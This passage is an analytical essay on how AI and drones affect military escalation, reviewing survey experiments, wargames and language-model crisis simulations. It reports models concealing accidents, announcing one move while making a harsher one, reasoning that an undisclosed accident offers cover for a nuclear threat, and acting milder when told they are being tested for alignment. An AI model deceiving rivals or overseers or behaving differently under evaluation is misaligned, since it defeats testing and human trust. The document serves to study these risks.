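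Doubt about whether an intrusion was deliberate or caused by a malfunction can calm a crisis or make it worse. A government that wants to avoid a fight may accept that it was a malfunction, whatever it privately believes. But a government that wants to test its neighbour's defences can falsely blame a malfunction, and if this happens often, people will stop believing honest explanations.

Confusion about who had done what mattered in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On the night of 7 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones and missiles against several places in India, but its military spokesmen denied it. India hit Pakistani air defences the next morning and described this as a reply of the same kind and intensity. Pakistanis who had heard only the denial had no reason to see it as a reply, and their chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". A false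 claim that the drones had malfunctioned could have had a similar effect. Such confusion probably makes an accident more likely to escalate, but this is only one case, and the confusion came from a denial, not from AI.

### Are threats more believable when a machine would carry them out?

Automation can also make a signal stronger. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader whose nuclear threats are hard to believe could make them credible by giving the decision to a computer, which would not be held back by fear of retaliation. They compare it to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

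They tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically once Russia's warning systems detected either NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

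In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. On average, people who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use after a NATO attack about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more reluctant to defy the threat, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to doing so, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. The automated version raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake by about 13 points. It did not significantly increase their support for military spending, so automating the threat seemed to bring Russia little extra long-term disadvantage.

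Schwartz and Horowitz worried that their wording had exaggerated the contrast. In February 2024 they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, leaving out the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz asked 117 members of Parliament to read both versions. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and did not think an accident significantly more likely with the automated system. It is odd that the automated threat worked better if the MPs did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the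 automated system, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

The results are mixed, and the scenario removed what would be the biggest doubt in practice, whether the system is really on. Russia could announce an automated launch system and leave it off. Still, all three experiments give some evidence that such a threat would help the side that made it, which gives a government a reason to build one. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation, and Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs something similar. A working system of the kind in the experiment would make an accident more likely to spread, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war with nobody left to overrule it. The threat might also make the other side more careful, and Schelling's brinkmanship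 has the same two effects.

### Better information

AI can also correct false beliefs. Rivals have reasons to lie to each other, as Fearon showed, but a state that can see for itself whether its neighbour is mobilising depends less on the neighbour's word. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim call one version of this "deterrence by detection". They argue that drones can reveal an adversary's preparations early enough for the defender to respond, so the adversary loses surprise.

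More accurate warning would help too. If software cut the invented sensor's false alarms from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of days, the chance of a false alarm during a two-week crisis would fall from 1.4 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. The remaining false alarms would be more convincing, because the officer in the crisis would now put the chance that an alarm meant a real attack at 99 per cent instead of 91. But he would probably have acted at 91 per cent anyway, so the added confidence matters less than having a tenth as many false alarms. Software also doesn't get tired or angry, and Horowitz notes that tired and angry people make many of the mistakes in war.

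Good information prevents a mistake only if people use it. The crew of the Vincennes and the Egyptian government in 1967 both had good information and did not use it. Better sensing should make accidents less likely, and it may also stop some from escalating, though how many depends on whether governments want to be corrected.

The same sensors can make a rival feel less safe if they help find its nuclear forces. Drones could follow missile launchers on land, and underwater sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This would create the pressure to strike early that Posen described, and an accident in a crisis would be more likely to spread as a result.

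Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. An attacker has to find all the launchers at once, send their positions to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they move. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and struggle to communicate. He adds that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has already beaten some of their forecasts by a wide margin. In a 2017 survey that he cites, researchers expected on average that it would take about 45 years to develop an algorithm that could do mathematical research, but AI already does it. Better algorithms don't by themselves improve batteries or underwater communication enough to remove those limits, though.

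### When nobody is on board

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) starts from this contrast and argues that leaders retaliate less for the loss of a drone because they have lost less and are less angry.

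Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. The players, in teams of three to five, acted as American planners helping an ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. In the scenario, Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

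All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They joked about the loss, and one team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

Seven games is a small sample, but the result would be an unlikely coincidence. If exactly three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes no matter what they lost, the chance that those would be the three whose aircrew had died was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Elected leaders might be more or less patient than these players. When Iran shot down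 an expensive American drone in 2019, President Trump pointed out that nobody was on board, and the United States answered with a cyberattack.

AI probably makes the other two factors worse. Governments send drones on missions for which they would not risk a crew, and in another wargame Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. In *Game of Drones*, an earlier version of the work, Lin-Greenberg expected drones to make clashes more frequent but less intense. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, is more worried, and warns that armed drones may make force look less risky and so lower the political barriers to using it.

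Whether drones make escalation less likely overall depends on the sizes of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state flies three times as many patrols because it has drones, and that its rival is twice as likely to shoot each one down. There will then be six times as many shootdowns, so drones reduce the total risk only if each shootdown is less than a sixth as likely to escalate as before. Lin-Greenberg's results make a large reduction believable but don't give a reliable figure for it, and he notes that repeated losses could eventually provoke a harsher response.

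### Drones over India and Pakistan

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a limited test outside the laboratory. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. Each used large numbers of drones against the other for the first time.

Neither military reacted to the drones with extreme alarm, according to Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 Indian drones between the evening of 8 May and midday on 9 May. India presented its strikes as replies to Pakistani attacks, not as revenge for its lost drones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's argument, although being attacked by a drone is different from losing one, and India did respond to Pakistan's drone attacks. India probably also lost several crewed jets on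 7 May, which it did not publicly admit. It said no pilots had died, which may have made those losses easier to tolerate too.

The drones' targets seem to have mattered more than their lack of a crew. India aimed many of its drones at air-defence radars, and each radar that Pakistan lost left it more exposed to Indian aircraft. Brookings warns that an attack on air defences can look like preparation for a much bigger assault. It places drones in a "murky middle ground" between artillery, which the two armies often exchange in Kashmir, and ballistic missiles, which may suggest that nuclear weapons will follow. The fighting grew on the night of 9 May, when India fired missiles at 11 Pakistani air bases. We can't tell whether the drones delayed this escalation or helped cause it.

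McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and military personnel from the two countries and concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Each side believed it was showing restraint and could control the fighting, which encouraged both to take larger risks. Several interviewees called it the region's first "non-contact war". One predicted that the next confrontation "will not start from zero", because both countries now see some attacks they used to avoid as possible. The drones may therefore have made individual incidents less provocative while helping to raise the level at which the next crisis begins.

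### Do people matter more than the technology?

Horowitz argues that psychology and the habits of organisations will shape the effect of AI more than the technology itself. He thinks the most important factor is the gap between how well a system works and how well its users think it works. In his account, people trust a technology too much when it is new and exciting. After some failures, they may trust it too little even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come to match its abilities.

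An officer who relies on a poor warning system may believe a false alarm, but too little trust can also be dangerous, because an officer who ignores a good system may miss the evidence that an alarm is false. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were already available, which probably hurt their army. A little distrust of systems that detect nuclear attacks may still be healthy.

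He also expects governments to make different choices with the same technology. A state confident that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike has little reason to risk automating them, but one that fears losing them, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. Autocrats have another motive to automate, because they often distrust their own soldiers. Most people consider an officer like Petrov, who breaks protocol when he doubts an alarm, a safeguard, but a dictator might consider him disloyal.

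Horowitz is less convincing when he reassures readers that armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly. The American military surely wanted Patriot to recognise friendly aircraft, but it left known faults in the main friend-or-foe system unrepaired. Some of the ways AI changes the risk depend less on trust than he implies. Cheap drones increase the number of encounters even if their operators understand them perfectly, and a system that can find a rival's missiles frightens that rival more the better it works.

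Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when an AI system is impressive enough for armed forces to deploy but still has serious faults that nobody has fixed. A very poor system may be fairly safe because no army will use it, and a very good one because it seldom fails. This helps explain why AI's effect is so hard to predict from its abilities alone.

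## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have reached the stage that Horowitz considers most dangerous. They are impressive enough that the American military already uses one in Maven, but they still make errors that nobody can reliably predict. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still write the assessments those people read and draft the options they choose from. Researchers can't safely test models in a real crisis, so they have them play leaders, or advise them, in simulated ones.

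### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of these experiments for *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

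On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced one move publicly and chose one privately, and the two did not have to match. It could pick from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time, and each then saw what the other had announced and done.

GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced in 72 to 75 per cent of their moves, and Gemini did so in half. Claude was less reliable when the stakes were higher. Its low-level moves matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its moves between a nuclear test and a limited nuclear strike went further than it had announced.

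The models also mispredicted each other's moves. GPT-5.2 tended to predict milder moves than its rivals made, while Gemini tended to predict harsher ones. Nuclear threats seldom deterred the other side, which de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. A nuclear move could be as mild as one side announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear move, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps harsher. The chance was higher if the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be high. The model was told that the change was an accident, but its rival saw only the harsher move.

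Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent), for a total of 46. These figures don't measure how often real armed forces have accidents, because they follow mostly from the games' accident rule. If each nuclear move has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, a game with 20 such moves has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident.

When an accident made a model's move harsher than intended, the model could have told its rival that it was a mistake, and the prompts invited it to consider doing so. No model ever did, whereas India admitted that its stray missile of 2022 was a mistake. In one game, Claude wrote in its private reasoning that the rival did not know about the accident, and that this might give cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

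The rivals took these accidents for deliberate moves. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the rivals had good reason for suspicion. About 70 in 100 of Claude's middle-level moves went further than it had announced, and on average accidents could explain at most 15 of those 70. A rival who assumed that every such move was deliberate would have been right nearly four times in five. Claude had misled its rivals so often that they would have had little reason to believe it if it had admitted to an accident.

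The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. In one game, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is one step below full nuclear war, so an accident of any size would have started one. In the other, it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident moved this up three steps, the most the rule allowed. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but it accepted a real chance of causing one by choosing actions so close to it. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

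### Restraint and deadlines

In nine of the games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games it played against other models. It usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its rivals learned that they could escalate without much risk. These games fit the deterrence model described earlier, in which mildness invites more pressure.

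The other twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever was ahead when it arrived won. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight it played against other models. In these games it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities, whereas without a deadline it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. Its earlier restraint helped it because its rivals did not predict an attack. Just before GPT-5.2's tactical strikes became a full nuclear war, Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons.

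The deadlines may not explain all of this change, since the scenarios that had them were also more frightening. In one, the enemy was trying to overthrow the model's government. In another, the briefing said that failing to act first meant certain destruction. (Claude did not take this at face value. Its reasoning in one game pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps, and it opened by pulling its forces back. It eventually won.)

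Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested deadlines more cleanly. Two models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best result was to attack a rival that did nothing, followed by peace, then by both attacking. Doing nothing while the rival attacked was worst. Four models played 80 games of each version:

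| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, but the players can send each other messages | 42.5% |
| Three players instead of two | 81% |
| Two players who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |

The game never lasted more than ten rounds, so the only difference between the first and last versions was whether the players knew this. In theory, that knowledge is enough to end the peace. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the tenth round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players expect an attack in the tenth round, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. The models may have learned this argument from textbooks. They often gave it in their private reasoning, and they also acted on it.

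The 65 per cent is harder to interpret because a player in this game does best by attacking a peaceful rival, so a model might start a war simply to gain from it. In Rousseau's stag hunt, by contrast, every hunter would rather cooperate as long as the others do. The effect of messages is more encouraging. Wars became about a third less common when the models could send them, even though a model could promise peace and attack anyway. Chupilkin warns against applying these results directly to governments.

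### Why did no model back down?

Eight of the 30 options in the nuclear tournament were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of these in any game. When the models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. Whichever side made the harsher move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model could still win after launching a full nuclear attack, because the game counted the outcome as mutual destruction only if both sides chose such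 an attack on the same turn. The game did not reward keeping the peace or saving lives. The briefings also encouraged escalation, and one warned that backing down would cause allies to defect.

Conceding would therefore usually have been a bad move. Real leaders can value peace for its own sake, and they may survive a concession or even be thanked for it. The tournament shows that these models will use nuclear threats to win when the rules reward it. It is much weaker evidence that they would refuse to compromise if someone asked them to end a crisis safely.

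### How often did they use nuclear weapons?

*AI Arms and Influence* uses the figure of 95 per cent for two different things. One is the share of games (20 out of 21) in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. A game counts even if neither side detonates a weapon.

Payne also gives 95 per cent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. But this category covers every move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two kinds of threat against cities that rank higher, so the share of games in which a nuclear weapon was actually used may be lower. Claude made moves in this category in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war happened only three times, twice because of the accident rule.

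Nuclear use was still common in the simulations by any reasonable count, although no government has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy since 1945. The models seemed to treat the destruction of cities, rather than the first nuclear explosion, as the limit.

### Are the models more aggressive than people?

The tournament had no human players, so we can't tell whether people would have behaved better under the same rules. An influential earlier experiment also had no human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and did not tell them that this was a simulation. All five models tested escalated in some form, and most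 did so even when the game began without a conflict. The models tended to build up their weapons in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now very old.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them an imaginary crisis near Taiwan, in which small Chinese militia boats confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. Separately, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of players in the same crisis. In the first move, each team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed or injured Chinese militia members, and the team had to decide how to handle China's response.

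Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, and after the accident all three were more likely to increase arms production. *AI Arms and Influence* oversimplifies when it cites this experiment as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, because the differences went in both directions.

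The models were worse at imitating the differences between people. Lamparth and colleagues described some of the simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. The simulated players also agreed with each other far too easily. A real team may include someone who objects, as Arkhipov reportedly did on the Soviet submarine. When a model writes a discussion between six advisers, all six may express the same opinion.

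In another game about Taiwan, described in Jaffer and Jones's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an American destroyer breaks down and Chinese forces block the ships that come to help. A committee of people and an unmodified GPT-4 each managed the crisis, and the people consistently played more aggressively, according to the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024). A single committee is weak evidence, since another group might have been more cautious. But together the two comparisons give little support to the idea that models are always more aggressive than people.

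### Can a better prompt make a model calmer?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that fears about these experiments are exaggerated because users can easily reduce escalation. They repeated the game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

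The original prompt required each model to write down its private thoughts about the situation before acting, and the average escalation score was 6.37. When Elbaum and Panter instead asked the model to write about ways to de-escalate and reduce risk, the score fell to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the danger of provoking others reduced the score to 4.61. Adding a short summary of research on escalation made little difference. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the score to 3.33 at the lowest setting tested.

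The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks. With the original prompt there had been about six across the ten games. The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, but their average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

This is a large improvement for such a small change, but all eight countries received the calming prompt, so none of them tried to exploit the others' restraint. GPT-5.2's losses suggest that a country using such a prompt could lose to rivals that do not. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, and a government will not keep using a model for long if it avoids escalation by giving up everything the government wants.

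A helpful sentence in a prompt can make a model less aggressive, but other changes, including some that look harmless, can make it more dangerous. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise the only nuclear power on the last turn of an imaginary contest. Launching would guarantee victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was certain to win without launching, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese.

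Touchent then kept this scenario and told the model which language to reason in:

| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Telling the model to write all its analysis in English, which it would probably have done anyway, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An official adding that instruction would have no reason to expect such an effect.

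Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese brings this out. This is plausible but untested, and it doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet also never launched in this scenario when the prompt was in French. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

### What if a model knows it is being tested?

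Governments will want to test models before they trust them, but the models may behave differently during a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The scenarios varied five factors, each set to low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

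Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, though by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score dropped by about 5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 27 to almost zero.

If a defence ministry bought only models that score below 10, the average model would pass if the ministry announced the purpose of the test and fail if it did not. Soldiers using the model would not begin each question by mentioning an alignment test, so the second result would better predict its behaviour in use.

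The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. On average, the relative weight of civilian deaths barely changed, while the chance of success and support at home counted for less. A tester who saw only the second set of answers could easily conclude that a model gives the most weight to civilian deaths, when in ordinary use it might give more to the chance of success.

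This does not prove that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence mentions human values, so the models may have treated it as a request to apply those values. Chupilkin notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "tested" from the effect of "alignment" or "human values". For a buyer, the problem is the same either way, because the good result depends on a sentence that won't be there when the model is in use.

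Knowing that a situation is artificial can also make a model less careful. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game, and most usually launched. Telling a model that it is being tested for good values and telling it that nothing is at stake may therefore have opposite effects. Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. Chupilkin recommends running both open and less obvious tests and reporting the difference between them.

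### Would it give the same advice twice?

Jensen and colleagues, who work at a Washington think tank and at Scale AI, a company that develops AI for the American military, wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the model had to recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

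The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and Claude never did. Even a low rate can matter if people ask often enough. If military staff asked Gemini about 50 unrelated crises like these, there would be about a 62 per cent chance that it recommended nuclear use at least once. Gemini also recommended no escalation at all more often than any other model, so its average behaviour would give little warning of this risk.

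The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second attempt might produce very different advice. Asking several times would help to reveal this, but agreement does not prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

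The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added sentences about threats to its survival. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference could be sensible, since some states rely more on nuclear threats than others. It could also reflect how people write about North Korea, in which case an American analyst who used a model to predict North Korea's next move might receive an exaggerated warning. Jensen and colleagues have no correct answers to check the models' choices against.

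### What can these games tell us about real crises?

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with wildly different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
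| *AI Arms and Influence*, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power on its last move | 93–100% of answers |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a longer game offers more chances to use a nuclear weapon, and the two middle rows may include some threats against cities. But these differences explain only a small part of the gap. The games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 20 per cent of games of that length, not all of them. Most of the gap must come from the instructions, the scoring and the situation, so no single number can measure how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear attack.

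Comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy than the overall rates. When Chupilkin added one sentence, all 20 models became less willing to start a war, and the sentence was almost certainly the cause. The size of the effect might be quite different in another setting, but the experiment shows that an announced test can give a misleading result. Similarly, the nuclear tournament shows that models may hide an accident when hiding it could help them win, but not how often they would do so in a real crisis.

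These experiments are also limited by their fixed menus of responses. A government in a crisis can ask for more information, consult an ally, send a private message or make an offer with conditions. To test how much the menus mattered, Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled an option already on the list, often with a condition attached. The menus were therefore less restrictive than they look, but leaving out conditions still matters because a condition can allow a rival to back down.

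Single questions may also miss changes in a model's behavior over a longer crisis, such as greater tolerance of civilian harm. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three chose some civilian targets, and the average score for civilian harm from their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

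By the time researchers publish such results, newer models have usually replaced the ones they tested. The models of 2024 are poor evidence about today's, and even GPT-5.2 has successors. But the sensitivity to wording has persisted, appearing in both GPT-3.5 and the 20 models that Chupilkin tested in 2026. A military system will also have its own instructions, documents and software, any of which could change its behaviour, so its owners would have to test the whole system as people will use it.

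None of these experiments included those people. The models' choices either took effect in the game or were recorded as results, and no officer read the advice and decided whether to follow it.

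## Do people who check AI output catch its mistakes?

Armed forces usually defend their use of AI by pointing out that a person checks its output before anyone acts on it. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, people who were supposed to make such checks stopped one serious mistake, in which a chatbot had misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship. They missed another, and American missiles hit a school that an outdated record listed as a military site.

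### The Chinese ship

In the spring, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The United States had gone to war vowing to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so the claim was alarming and easy to believe. Lillis and Cohen reported this for CNN on 18 September, based on accounts from four people.

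The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the American military's commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its official cargo list). According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, a format military decision-makers are used to trusting, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) points out.

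| Stage | What happened | Did a check work? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reads the chatbot's answer | The chatbot has misidentified the cargo | No. The analyst passes the claim on |
| The analyst writes it up | AI puts the claim into the standard format | No. The claim now looks more reliable |
| Other people read the report | It spreads across the military and causes alarm | No. Nobody is known to have objected |
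| Commanders plan a boarding | Armed teams get ready and aircraft take off | No. Commanders treat the report as accurate |
| The boarding is about to begin | Officials look at the underlying intelligence | Yes. They find the error and call off the operation |

The analyst probably had the best chance to catch the error, because the intelligence about the manifest was available to compare with the chatbot's answer. Everyone after that received a finished report, and its format may have done as much harm as the original mistake. A standard report used to take a trained person some work, so the format was weak evidence that somebody had thought about the contents. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds even if nobody has. The officials who finally looked closely seem to have learned only then that AI had been involved, so they had no special reason to doubt the report earlier.

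NORAD's officers caught the mistake in 1979 by going back to the original evidence. By then, aircraft were already flying, and anyone tracking them would have had to guess what they were for.

### What nobody has explained

CNN could not find out whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. This may not matter much, since according to a former senior official, the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

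More importantly, nobody has said what the ship was carrying. An experienced analyst working without AI might have made the same mistake if the cargo was industrial equipment that a nuclear programme could also use. But if it was furniture, the chatbot's error was much stranger, and somebody should have noticed it sooner.

The biggest gap in the story is that it doesn't explain why officials took a closer look. If a rule required them to verify the intelligence before any boarding, they would probably catch the next error of this kind too. But it may have depended on one person having a bad feeling about the report, as Petrov did about his alarm in 1983, and that person might have been off duty on another day. Accounts also differ on who took the closer look. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts",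 while most others mention only officials. TechRadar's *‘It almost started a war’* says nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the boarding, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got it wrong.

There is no official account to check this against. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, where the intelligence originated, did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, had not replied to the news agency AFP when AFP wrote its story, which The Standard published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. The many other outlets that reported the story were all repeating CNN, so the evidence is still what four anonymous people told one news organisation.

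One of those people said that the report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* more cautiously expected a boarding to cause a significant diplomatic incident. China could have responded in many ways short of fighting, and history suggests that leaders usually pull back when they see a war coming. But this mistake would have been hard to smooth over. Beijing would have been right to think that American commanders had ordered the boarding on purpose. If Washington had then explained that a chatbot had misread some paperwork, Chinese leaders might well have considered this an insulting excuse.

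One source told CNN that similar AI fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. More than 1.3 million people at the Pentagon used its GenAI.mil service within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar. With that much use, even rare errors could get past careful checkers. Suppose, as a hypothetical rate, that 1 in 100,000 of 30 million prompts puts a dangerous falsehood into a report. If people catch 99 per cent of the 300 resulting reports, they still miss three.

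### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told the Los Angeles Times how this happened (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

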